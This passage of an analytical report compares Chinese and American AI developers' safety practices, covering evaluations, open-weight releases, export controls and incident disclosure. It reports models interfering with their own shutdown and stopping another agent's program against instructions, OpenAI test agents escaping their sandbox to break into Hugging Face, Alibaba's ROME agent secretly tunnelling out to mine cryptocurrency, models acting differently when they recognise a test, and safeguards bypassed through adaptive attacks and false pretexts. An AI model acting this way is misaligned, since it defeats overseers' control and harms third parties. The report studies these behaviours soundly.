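| Interfered with its own shutdown | 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, 12% with them | 39% after a warning of shutdown, 2% when told to allow it |
| Compared with earlier DeepSeek models | Substantially safer | Safer in several tests |

The figures of 40% and 39% describe different models in different tests, so their similarity is not a replication. Comparing the two figures from the same tester is more informative. An explicit instruction or an added guardrail removed most of the behaviour, which gives developers a simple way to reduce it, but the behaviour came back wherever nobody had thought to give the instruction. In another of Fangcun's tests, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory after being told to leave it alone.

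Concordia compared V4 Pro with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five risk areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help people with laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

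The model's safeguards were weaker than its capability results might suggest. When Concordia AI used attacks that adapted to the model's answers, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale. Guardrails improved resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with guardrails on, but broke safety rules much more often without guardrails.

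Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the tests pointed to problems common to large models, not specific to DeepSeek, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. His claim is credible, since METR found American companies' agents taking deceptive steps to finish their tasks. The article in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, also describes DeepSeek's model as "approaching or matching" leading closed models in several areas. The Reuters report led with the shutdown results, so readers of the two articles could form opposite impressions of the same test.

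### What can mislead in a comparison

Results for one DeepSeek model are weak evidence about the company's next one. V4 Pro became substantially safer by Concordia's measure between April and August 2026, although the two versions' names differ only by a date. Comparing DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, with the newest Claude mixes up progress over time with differences between countries. The finding that Kimi K3's safeguards let cyberattacks through may also be out of date for Moonshot's own service, because the company was curbing such use by October.

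The same model can be safe on one hosting service and unsafe on another, because each host chooses its own filters. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited Kimi K3 and published the logs, found that some of its refusal figures measured the host's behaviour as well as the model's. Its results on misalignment and persuasion also differed several-fold between two configurations of the same model.

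Models that users have altered do even worse. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, describes a benchmark that tests whether the major closed and open-weight models will help with terrorism. The models generally did poorly, but open-weight models modified to stop refusing had almost no guardrails left. Testers should therefore say whether they used the hosted service, the original weights or a modified copy, and a comparison between countries should use the same option for both. No option is neutral, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are not. Testing hosted services ignores what people can do with the Chinese weights, while testing the weights directly leaves out most American models.

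The language of a test can distort its results in either direction. Chinese companies prepare their chatbots for a filing procedure designed for the Chinese public, so a model may refuse more reliably in Chinese than an English test suggests. But the best-known safety benchmarks are in English and public, so a developer can train a model to pass them without making it safer elsewhere. Testers can check for both effects by writing new questions, asking each one in both languages, and reporting the results for each language separately.

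Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Concordia, Fangcun and Anzen all report this, for DeepSeek's models and for Kimi K3. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. But a model that takes a shutdown scenario for a game may resist in the test and comply in real use, which would make it look less safe than it is. The problem affects American models too, and correcting for it in only one country's models will produce a false difference between the two.

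Unequal capability also makes safety scores hard to compare. A weak model may attempt a harmful task and fail, and a careless test will count that failure as safe behaviour. This would inflate the safety scores of the country whose models are less capable. A stronger model also has more chances to misbehave, because it can finish long tasks in which breaking a rule brings some advantage. Comparing models of similar capability removes much of this distortion.

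Who runs the test also matters. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the controls on chip exports to China. Concordia has signed formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, and worked with Z.ai in September on a risk framework for open-weight models, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report. The contract for the V4 Pro test fixed the fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to review or veto the findings, but a consultancy still has an interest in further work, and a client can still choose which model to submit.

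Outsiders can account for such interests by looking for results that run against them. Concordia's clients are Chinese, but its first report rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the safest. CAISI reported that its hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 failed, even though its department wants American models to win.

### Where Chinese and American testers agree

Testers in the two countries have little reason to support each other's claims, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any single result. They agree most clearly on capability. Shanghai AI Lab found two American models well ahead of every Chinese one at cyberattacks, and American and British government testers also ranked American models ahead, using newer models and different tasks. Concordia also rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro below the leading closed models in all five areas it assessed.

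Concordia and CAISI also agree that the best American safeguards are stronger than most Chinese ones. Concordia found that only the Claude and GPT families consistently withstood attempts to bypass their safeguards, and CAISI found that Chinese models were more likely than American ones to answer sensitive biological questions. This agreement covers Anthropic and OpenAI but not xAI, whose models had a sharply rising risk of loss of control in Concordia's report, and it provides little evidence about Meta.

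US and Chinese testers have both seen Chinese safeguards improve. CAISI found GLM-5.2 less willing than other Chinese models to answer sensitive biological questions, and both Chinese groups that tested DeepSeek found its newer models safer than their predecessors. Remler's claim that Chinese developers have done nothing about severe risks was doubtful when he made it, and these results make it harder to defend. However, the results cover only two companies' models, and nobody has published an equally detailed test of the newest models from ByteDance or MiniMax. Báo Mới reports that Tencent had Fangcun and Alice, a start-up with Israeli and American roots, assess its Hy4 model before releasing the weights in November.

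Several testers link weaker safety to the arrival of reasoning models. Remler saw refusals drop sharply when Chinese companies switched to reasoning models, CAICT measured a tripling of harmful output from one such model under attack, and Shanghai AI Lab placed some in its yellow zone when most other models were in the green zone. Concordia's data, which include American models, also show safety failing to keep up with capability. A shared technical cause is therefore more likely than habitual neglect by Chinese developers, although OpenAI and Anthropic evidently dealt with the problem better than most.

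Studies offer much less agreement on loss of control. The US government's published results on Chinese models deal mainly with capability, misuse and hijacking, while the shutdown results come from Chinese groups and concern only DeepSeek. Nobody has yet run the same shutdown tests on all the leading models of both countries, with the same instructions and guardrails, so there is almost no evidence that either country's models are easier to control.

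## Open-weight releases and what they show about caution

After testing a model, the developer has to decide what to do about the results. That decision matters most when a company publishes the model's weights, because it cannot take them back. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights and most American ones don't, so people who argue that Chinese companies care less about severe risks now cite open weights as evidence.

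### What changes when the weights are public

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can see how people use it, ban a customer, tighten a filter or take the model offline. A company that releases the model's weights can do none of this to downloaded copies. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Travis Lanham, a founder of the security company Armadin, said that an attacker could run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, concludes that released models "cannot be contained".

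The largest models are hard to run, which limits who can misuse them this way. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology report, puts the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. That is far too large for a home computer, but a government or a criminal group that can rent servers could still run the model.

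Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. For the *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), Anzen Research could run the model without Moonshot's filter, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat its tests. With a closed model, outsiders need the developer's help to switch off the safeguards around it.

### DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released V4 in spring 2026 without publishing any results of tests for severe risks. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, Z.ai then released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use or modification. Within about a week, Axios reported, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round the model's safeguards, for example by claiming to be protecting their own company. Jason Baker, the security consultant who described the forums,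 added that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs found in real use were not very good.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and immediately made it available through its own services. It promised to release the weights by 27 July, explaining that it was working out technical details with hosting companies and open-source developers (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). About a week after the announcement, the British and American government testers reported that the model's cyber safeguards were weak, but Moonshot kept to its date. It published the weights with a technical report and some of the software needed to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

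The Chinese government could have stopped any of these releases. Webster (2026), who edits Stanford's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. His inference is about the state, and the three companies may have reached the same judgement themselves or never considered whether the risk was acceptable.

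### GLM-5.3 and the two-week hold

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted time to test it and strengthen its controls. None of the three earlier releases had such a delay.

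The danger was partly of Z.ai's own making. The company had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in simulated environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws then grew more than Z.ai had intended. Z.ai published these scores from its own tests:

| Model | CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | ExploitBench (building working exploits) |
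|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Not given | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Not given | 32.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 matched the best American models of the time in the first column but was well behind them in the second, which is more relevant to attacks. Z.ai published both scores, although the second was less flattering and showed a more alarming jump from GLM-5.2.

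Paying customers could use the model from the first day through Z.ai's API and coding products, while selected security partners worked with it in controlled environments. Everyone else would be able to download it after the hold. SemiAnalysis and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* both list the model as available to customers at launch, although Axios describes the partner programme as if only the partners had access. The hold therefore applied to the weights, and Z.ai could still monitor and block users in the meantime.

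Much less is known about what the safety evaluation covered. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) mentions only "additional safety evaluation", and the other launch reports name no partners, tests or pass marks. The benchmark scores do not show whether a hostile user could remove the model's safeguards by retraining it, which is the more important question for a model that anyone can modify.

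Z.ai first released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence. It confirmed that this was Ox Alpha, a model it had offered anonymously and that had become popular with developers. The full model was still on hold at that point. Z.ai had probably released its weights by 22 September, when, according to SiliconANGLE, Xiaomi compared its own new open-weight model with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. By then, AI Safety in China's newsletter had described the whole sequence as a "staged model release".

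Z.ai did not claim that the hold would solve the problem, and acknowledged in its announcement on X that it could not control how people would use or modify the model once the weights were public. It argued that the release would help defenders, saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". It also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws. Z.ai says its models found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Their severity is less clear, because Axios describes more than 1,000 of them as critical or high, while SemiAnalysis describes 1,097 as medium to high.

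On 17 August, soon after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI loses customers to such models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, but neither fact makes the warning wrong. Z.ai had just given much the same reason for its delay.

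### Moonshot's limits on cyber offence

Moonshot chose to limit the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October and released with open weights on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and training environments while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these limits. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

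For an open-weight model, leaving a skill out of training works better than training the model to refuse. A user can train away a refusal fairly easily, but teaching a missing skill takes data, computing power and some expertise. The omission is not permanent, however, and a model with strong general coding skills may recover much of what its developer left out.

The limits were also modest. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed American models set that frontier, so the company could stay within this limit while publishing a model far more dangerous than any earlier open one. In the results that ITHome reproduces, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, more than twice Kimi K3's score in Z.ai's tests and well above GLM-5.3's 54.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.0%.

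Moonshot's licence also has conditions, but the reported ones are commercial, and a criminal would ignore any licence. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains that a company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Very large products must display the model's name.

### China's draft export controls

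The Chinese government began to assert authority over such releases a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. It was still a draft on 17 November, two days after the deadline for comments, but its requirement to register any export of a listed technology in advance applied immediately, including to exports already under way.

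Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a newsletter from an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, sets out what the draft would prohibit and allow. Combined with the ministry's explanations, the main rules for AI models are these:

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Export AI that is highly capable of generating malicious code and evading defences | Prohibited |
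| Export AI that helps to find software flaws | Licence, above set levels of capability |
| Hand a leading model's weights to a foreign company | Licence |
| Publish a leading model's weights | Automatic licence |
| Serve foreign users through an app or programming interface | No licence |
| Export technology that is already public | Not covered |

A model counts as leading if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, since the largest training runs used about a fifth as many calculations. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, would count as leading only through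 the rankings. Parameter count is a crude measure of danger, and a company could design its model to stay just below two trillion.

So far the rules have not stopped open releases. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week, though its source is a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Moonshot then published a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A ministry spokesperson suggested that an automatic licence would be immediate, but Colville notes that there is no automatic licensing procedure for technology yet, and that the one for imported goods usually takes ten working days. He expects officials to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, though they could later use the same procedure to delay or block one.

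The ban on malicious code could matter more for severe risks, because automatic licences are only for restricted technologies and a model that officials classed as prohibited could not get one. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis suggests that the ban depends on whether a system is for attacking critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, as well as on what it can do, so it might not cover a general-purpose model with strong exploit skills.

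The Commerce Ministry said China's draft AI export controls would prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk finds that many of the draft's entries mainly protect intellectual property, and that one would require licences for deals like Meta's attempted purchase of Manus, an agent company founded in China. The draft is evidence that the state wants control over its best technology, partly for safety, but offers little evidence of how careful Moonshot or Z.ai are, since neither company wrote it.

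### Restricted releases in the United States

American companies have withheld some models from the public because of cybersecurity risks. Anthropic used Claude Mythos to discover old flaws in widely used software, including the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. Webster writes that the company then gave access only to organisations it trusted, so they could strengthen their defences, and later developed a less capable version for the public.

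OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. It classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level and said only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

These restrictions have no end date, while Z.ai announced at the start when its hold would end. An American company can also tighten its restrictions if it discovers a problem later. However, a closed developer gives up less by restricting access. Anthropic and OpenAI can still sell the restricted model to approved customers and a weaker version to everyone else, whereas a company that built its reputation on open weights loses some of that reputation when it withholds them. The American companies were also restricting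 more capable models, so their decisions don't show what Anthropic would have done with a model at GLM-5.3's level.

American developers publish weights too. Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer on 10 August, four days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Mark Zuckerberg used the occasion to call for lower American barriers to open models, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* names OpenAI and France's Mistral among the other companies that publish weights. Treating open weights as proof of carelessness would mean calling all these companies careless.

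### Does publishing weights mean caring less about safety?

Chinese start-ups have strong commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. They lack the chips to serve many users themselves, but open weights let other companies run the models for them, as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explained in 2025. For example, three days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity, Scientific American reported. Publishing also attracts investors and skilled staff.

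Alibaba's decisions support this explanation. The company can serve far more customers through its cloud business, and it kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed. Webster thinks it most likely did so for business reasons. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing its largest models while seeking a share of the revenue from companies that host them. Alibaba probably didn't become more concerned about safety for just one generation of models.

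The state also encourages openness. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping called for more open source in a speech in Shanghai, according to The Wire China (2026). Beijing's municipal government promoted the model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Local authorities also compete to attract AI developers with subsidies and vouchers for computing power, Lawfare reports, though developers of closed models presumably want these too. The state does not require openness, as Alibaba's closed Qwen shows, and its encouragement may not last. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, officials may introduce different rules for different levels of risk.

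Open models also help defenders, as Z.ai claims. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. A careful developer could reasonably count such uses in favour of publishing. But two weeks is a short head start for defenders, who have to find each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it, while attackers can start using a new model the day it is released.

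Until recently, the best argument for the Chinese companies was that their models could do less harm. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models in exploit tests, so publishing it gave attackers much less than publishing Mythos would have. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why the gap might persist. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, the model would have learned little about advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block answers about them.

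This argument is weakening quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, close to the 78.0% that Z.ai reported in August for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to registered organisations. The two figures come from different companies' tests and may not be strictly comparable, but the best open-weight models in November 2026 seem to have been near a level at which an American company had decided to restrict access.

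Webster describes another reason why Beijing may feel safe. Chinese experts told him that American companies would probably encounter any new danger first, which would give Chinese officials time to block the next open release. That works for dangers that appear as soon as a model is in use, but not for dangers that become clear only after a Chinese company has published a similar model, because officials can't recall it.

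Publishing a model's weights is evidence of how cautious a developer is, mainly because the developer can't undo it, whereas one that waits can still publish later. The developer also has to consider what other people may add to the model over the following years, including better tools and new training. A careful developer should therefore demand more evidence of safety before publishing weights than before opening a chatbot. *Beyond the Binary* proposes such a rule, under which developers would open a model only with credible evidence that they can reduce its risks.

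How strongly a release suggests carelessness depends on how likely a careful company in the same position would be to publish the same model. As a made-up example, suppose every careless company would publish a certain model, and 90% of careful ones would too, because the model is weak and the business reasons are strong. An observer who thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless should then raise the chance of carelessness from 50% to only about 53% when it publishes. If the model were so dangerous that only 20% of careful companies would publish it, the chance would rise to about 83%. For the same reason, publishing V4 or Kimi K3 was weak evidence of carelessness, but publishing a model with the exploit skills of GPT-6 Astra would be strong evidence.

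### What a delayed release shows

Z.ai's hold shows that the company recognised a severe risk in its own model, said so publicly and accepted a small disadvantage. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese developers ignore such risks. The filing rules did not require Z.ai to do this, and it did less for GLM-5.2.

The length of Z.ai's hold, however, is weak evidence about its caution. Moonshot took 11 days after launch to publish Kimi K3's weights, for technical reasons, and 12 days to publish those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a gap of about two weeks was normal even without a safety evaluation. Z.ai might have needed much of that time anyway. Two weeks was also not obviously too short for an evaluation, since OpenAI gave its outside testers up to three weeks with GPT-5.5.

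It matters more whether the evaluation could have changed the outcome. Z.ai announced at launch, before the evaluation had finished, that the weights "will be publicly available soon in two weeks". It may have been willing to miss that date, but it didn't say what result would have made it do so. Moonshot's change to its model is better evidence on this point because the company accepted worse performance on one kind of task, though it also decided for itself how much worse.

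Z.ai could give better evidence of caution with its next model by stating beforehand which test result would stop it from publishing the weights. The tests would have to include a version of the model that experts had retrained to remove its refusals, since some users will do the same. Named outside testers would need permission to publish their findings, whatever the result. Z.ai may soon have the chance to do this, because its founder, Tang Jie, expected an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026. If the company then missed its own release date because of a bad result, or withheld the weights while a competitor published its own, that would be much stronger evidence of caution than a delay with a fixed end date.

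## How to test a claim that one country's developers focus less on safety

Z.ai announced that it was holding back a model for safety tests, but such announcements are rare. More often, a developer releases a model without publishing results on severe risks, and critics conclude that it never ran the tests. The more often companies that run these tests keep the results private, the weaker that conclusion is.

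### What a missing report proves

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to have tested its new model for severe risks or not, and the company then publishes nothing. It would have had nothing to publish if it ran no tests, but it may also have run them and stayed silent. The table shows 200 hypothetical companies of this kind, 100 of which ran the tests.

| How often companies that test stay silent | Silent companies that tested | Silent companies that did not test | Chance that a silent company tested |
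|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 5% | 5 | 100 | About 5% |

In the first row, silence lowers the chance that a company tested from 50% to 37.5%, which should hardly change anyone's mind. In the second row, silence is almost conclusive evidence that the company did not test. If *p* is the starting chance that a company tested and *s* is the silence rate among companies that test, the chance after silence is *ps* ÷ (*ps* + 1 − *p*). With the first row's silence rate, an observer who began at 80%, perhaps because the company has a safety team, would still be at about 71%.

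Nobody has measured how often developers run safety tests without reporting them, but the rate probably differs between the two countries. California's reporting law gives large American developers little room to stay silent about tests they have run, and China has no equivalent law.

Whether a company publishes its safety tests may depend on custom as much as law. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, cite a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. They also quote Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange. She said that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help raise money, while Chinese companies avoid the subject because regulators and investors are wary of a model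 that sounds risky. If she is right, the first row is closer to the Chinese situation and the second to the American one, though a lack of published results never makes it more likely that a company tested.

Someone who searches only in English will miss reports in Chinese and so underestimate how much companies publish. Chinese companies also give the internet regulator test results that the public never sees. But these filings mostly concern forbidden content, so they give good reason to expect unpublished content tests but little reason to expect unpublished tests for weapons risks.

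A developer that publishes no safety information when it releases a model may publish it later. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no system card. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the company's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations but gave no results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, about six weeks after the release. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covered malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It would probably have been wrong to conclude in July 2025 that xAI did no testing.

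DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published a safety report on it months later, in an appendix to a revised version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Some of the results date from April, so the report doesn't prove that DeepSeek tested the model before releasing it. The published tests cover harmful answers and bias, not dangerous capabilities.

### Why disclosing incidents can make a careful company look worse

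Outsiders also judge companies by their accidents. An accident becomes public only if someone notices and discloses it, and careful companies are likely to do both more often. In 2026, American developers disclosed several incidents in which their models acted without permission.

The best documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI limited it to the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes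 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The technical report showed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Axios covered this under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the company would have received better press if the technical report had been vaguer.

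However, OpenAI could hardly have hidden the attack itself. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's choice was mainly how much detail to publish. The incident also began in a safety test, and a company that never tests its models' hacking skills cannot have this kind of accident.

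The Alibaba case was easier to keep quiet. Researchers linked to the company were training ROME, an agent for programming tasks, when the firewall flagged strange traffic from the training servers. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that the researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly set firewall rule. But the alerts continued, and they coincided with periods when the agent was running code. Without being told to, ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency.

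Alibaba's team described the cryptocurrency mining incident in a research paper, which the press covered in March 2026. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* says the researchers noticed only because of the firewall. With weaker monitoring, they would have missed the same misbehavior and had nothing to report. The paper is a counterexample to any claim that Chinese companies never disclose incidents, but it doesn't show that Alibaba reports every one.

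A made-up comparison shows how large the distortion can be:

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 10 | 30 |
| Share the company notices | 80% | 20% |
| Share of noticed incidents it discloses | 75% | One in six |
| Incidents the public hears about | 6 | 1 |

Counting news reports would make the careful company look six times as dangerous, although it had a third as many incidents. Public databases have the same problem and contain other errors. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, justifies its classification by citing an unrelated lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot. Researchers should therefore read the entries before counting them. They will learn more by asking who discovered each incident, how long that took, whether the company had to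 disclose it, and what the company changed afterwards.

### A procedure for comparing developers

A fair comparison takes seven steps:

1. Write down the claim and decide which kind of evidence it needs: stated priorities, published practice, measured model behaviour or effort inside the company.
2. Choose the companies, models and cut-off date before looking at any results.
3. Match the models by capability and release method, and allow for company size.
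4. Search the same kinds of sources for every company, in English and Chinese.
5. Have at least two people classify the documents, if possible without knowing which country they come from.
6. Compare the gap between the countries with the spread within each.
7. Report what the search did not find and where it looked.

The choice of companies can decide the result. The Future of Life Institute graded three of the seven Chinese developers, and Siddiqui and colleagues studied company papers from only three American developers. A rule such as "every developer with a model less than nine months behind the best one on 1 December 2026" gives researchers less room to pick companies that produce the result they want, particularly if they publish the rule before they start.

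CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek is a useful example of matching in one respect. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so readers could compare open-weight models with each other as well as with closed ones. When CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 on cloud-based processors, it also reproduced one of the developer's published scores to check that a faulty setup was not making the model look worse. Company size matters most for counts of papers or staff, which researchers should report both in total and relative to the company's headcount.

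A search has to go beyond the launch announcement. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the R1 paper published in September 2025, has its safety report in the supplementary material, where a quick search would miss it. Specific Chinese terms such as 生物武器 (biological weapons) or 失控 (loss of control) work better than *anquan*, which is too broad. It also helps to record whom each document was written for. Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own public.

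The researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled passages by risk and by type of policy. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often their judgements had matched. That rate would show readers how much the results depend on who does the labelling.

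Raw agreement can overstate how reliable such work is. Suppose two people each label 10% of passages as being about severe risks, and agree on 90% of all passages. If they had labelled at random at the same rate, they would still have agreed on 82%, because both leave most passages unlabelled. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. Here that is (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or about 0.44, which is only moderate agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect.

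An assistant can hide each passage's country from the labellers by translating everything into one language and removing names, places and references to national laws. Some passages will still be recognisable, such as one about "core socialist values". Researchers can ask the labellers to guess each passage's country, and check whether the results differ where they guessed correctly.

With so few companies, a gap between the countries' averages can easily be due to chance. One check is to ignore nationality and see how often a random division would produce as large a gap. The eight American and Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index can form 56 groups of three. Three of those groups, including the actual Chinese one, have an average at least as low as the Chinese companies' average, so a random group would average that low about 5% of the time. Safety frameworks divide the countries more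 sharply. The three Chinese companies are the only ones of the eight without a framework, and a random group of three would consist of exactly those companies one time in 56. These figures are a rough guide, because the companies were not chosen at random.

The last step is to avoid treating "not found" as "not done". Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a 0 for its public training data because DeepSeek disclosed nothing about it. That is reasonable for a transparency index, but the score doesn't measure how the company chose its data. A good record would distinguish four cases: the company published results, it claimed to have tested but gave no results, it said it had not tested, or the search found nothing. Z.ai's statement that it commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release belongs in the third group, and DeepSeek's silence on outside testing in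 the same months belongs in the fourth.

### "Chinese developers publish less on severe risks"

This claim is the easiest of the three to test because it is about what developers publish. A missing report is itself a finding, so nobody has to guess what happened inside the company. A test would need every developer's safety framework and the reports on matched models, and would record which risks each document covers.

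Researchers would have to decide beforehand whether a report that a developer commissioned counts as the developer's own publication. If it does, DeepSeek has now published on severe risks, because it paid for Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro. The claim also needs a date, since xAI went from no model card at launch to a fairly broad one in nine months.

General transparency scores are poor evidence of how much developers focus on safety because they mostly measure other things. Pledges contain no results, and Shanghai AI Lab is not one of the companies.

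The amount a developer publishes is also a poor measure of the quality of its reports. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that the companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, mean that a model is safe. It describes this as a problem especially in biology and cyberattacks. A comparison would therefore need to record separately whether each report gives a result, a danger threshold and a reason for the threshold. Any US lead in reported results might shrink if the comparison also counted reasons.

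### "Chinese models have weaker safeguards"

Only tests of the models can support a claim that one country's developers focus less on safety. The tests need to specify who is trying to get past the safeguards, because an ordinary user of DeepSeek's chatbot faces more of them than someone who has downloaded the weights.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the safety checks on DeepSeek's own service. Software compares each question with a list of keywords. If one matches, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, reviews the conversation under 11 safety rules, and the system can then withdraw the answer. One rule covers advice on weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking. The paper recommends that other companies hosting R1 build something similar.

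DeepSeek reported R1's results both with and without the filter, but reported results for other companies' models only with whatever filters those companies used. In the journal version, DeepSeek rates R1 alone as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and rates it much higher with the filter. Critics and defenders of DeepSeek could therefore quote different ratings, because one covers the model alone and the other covers the model with its filter.

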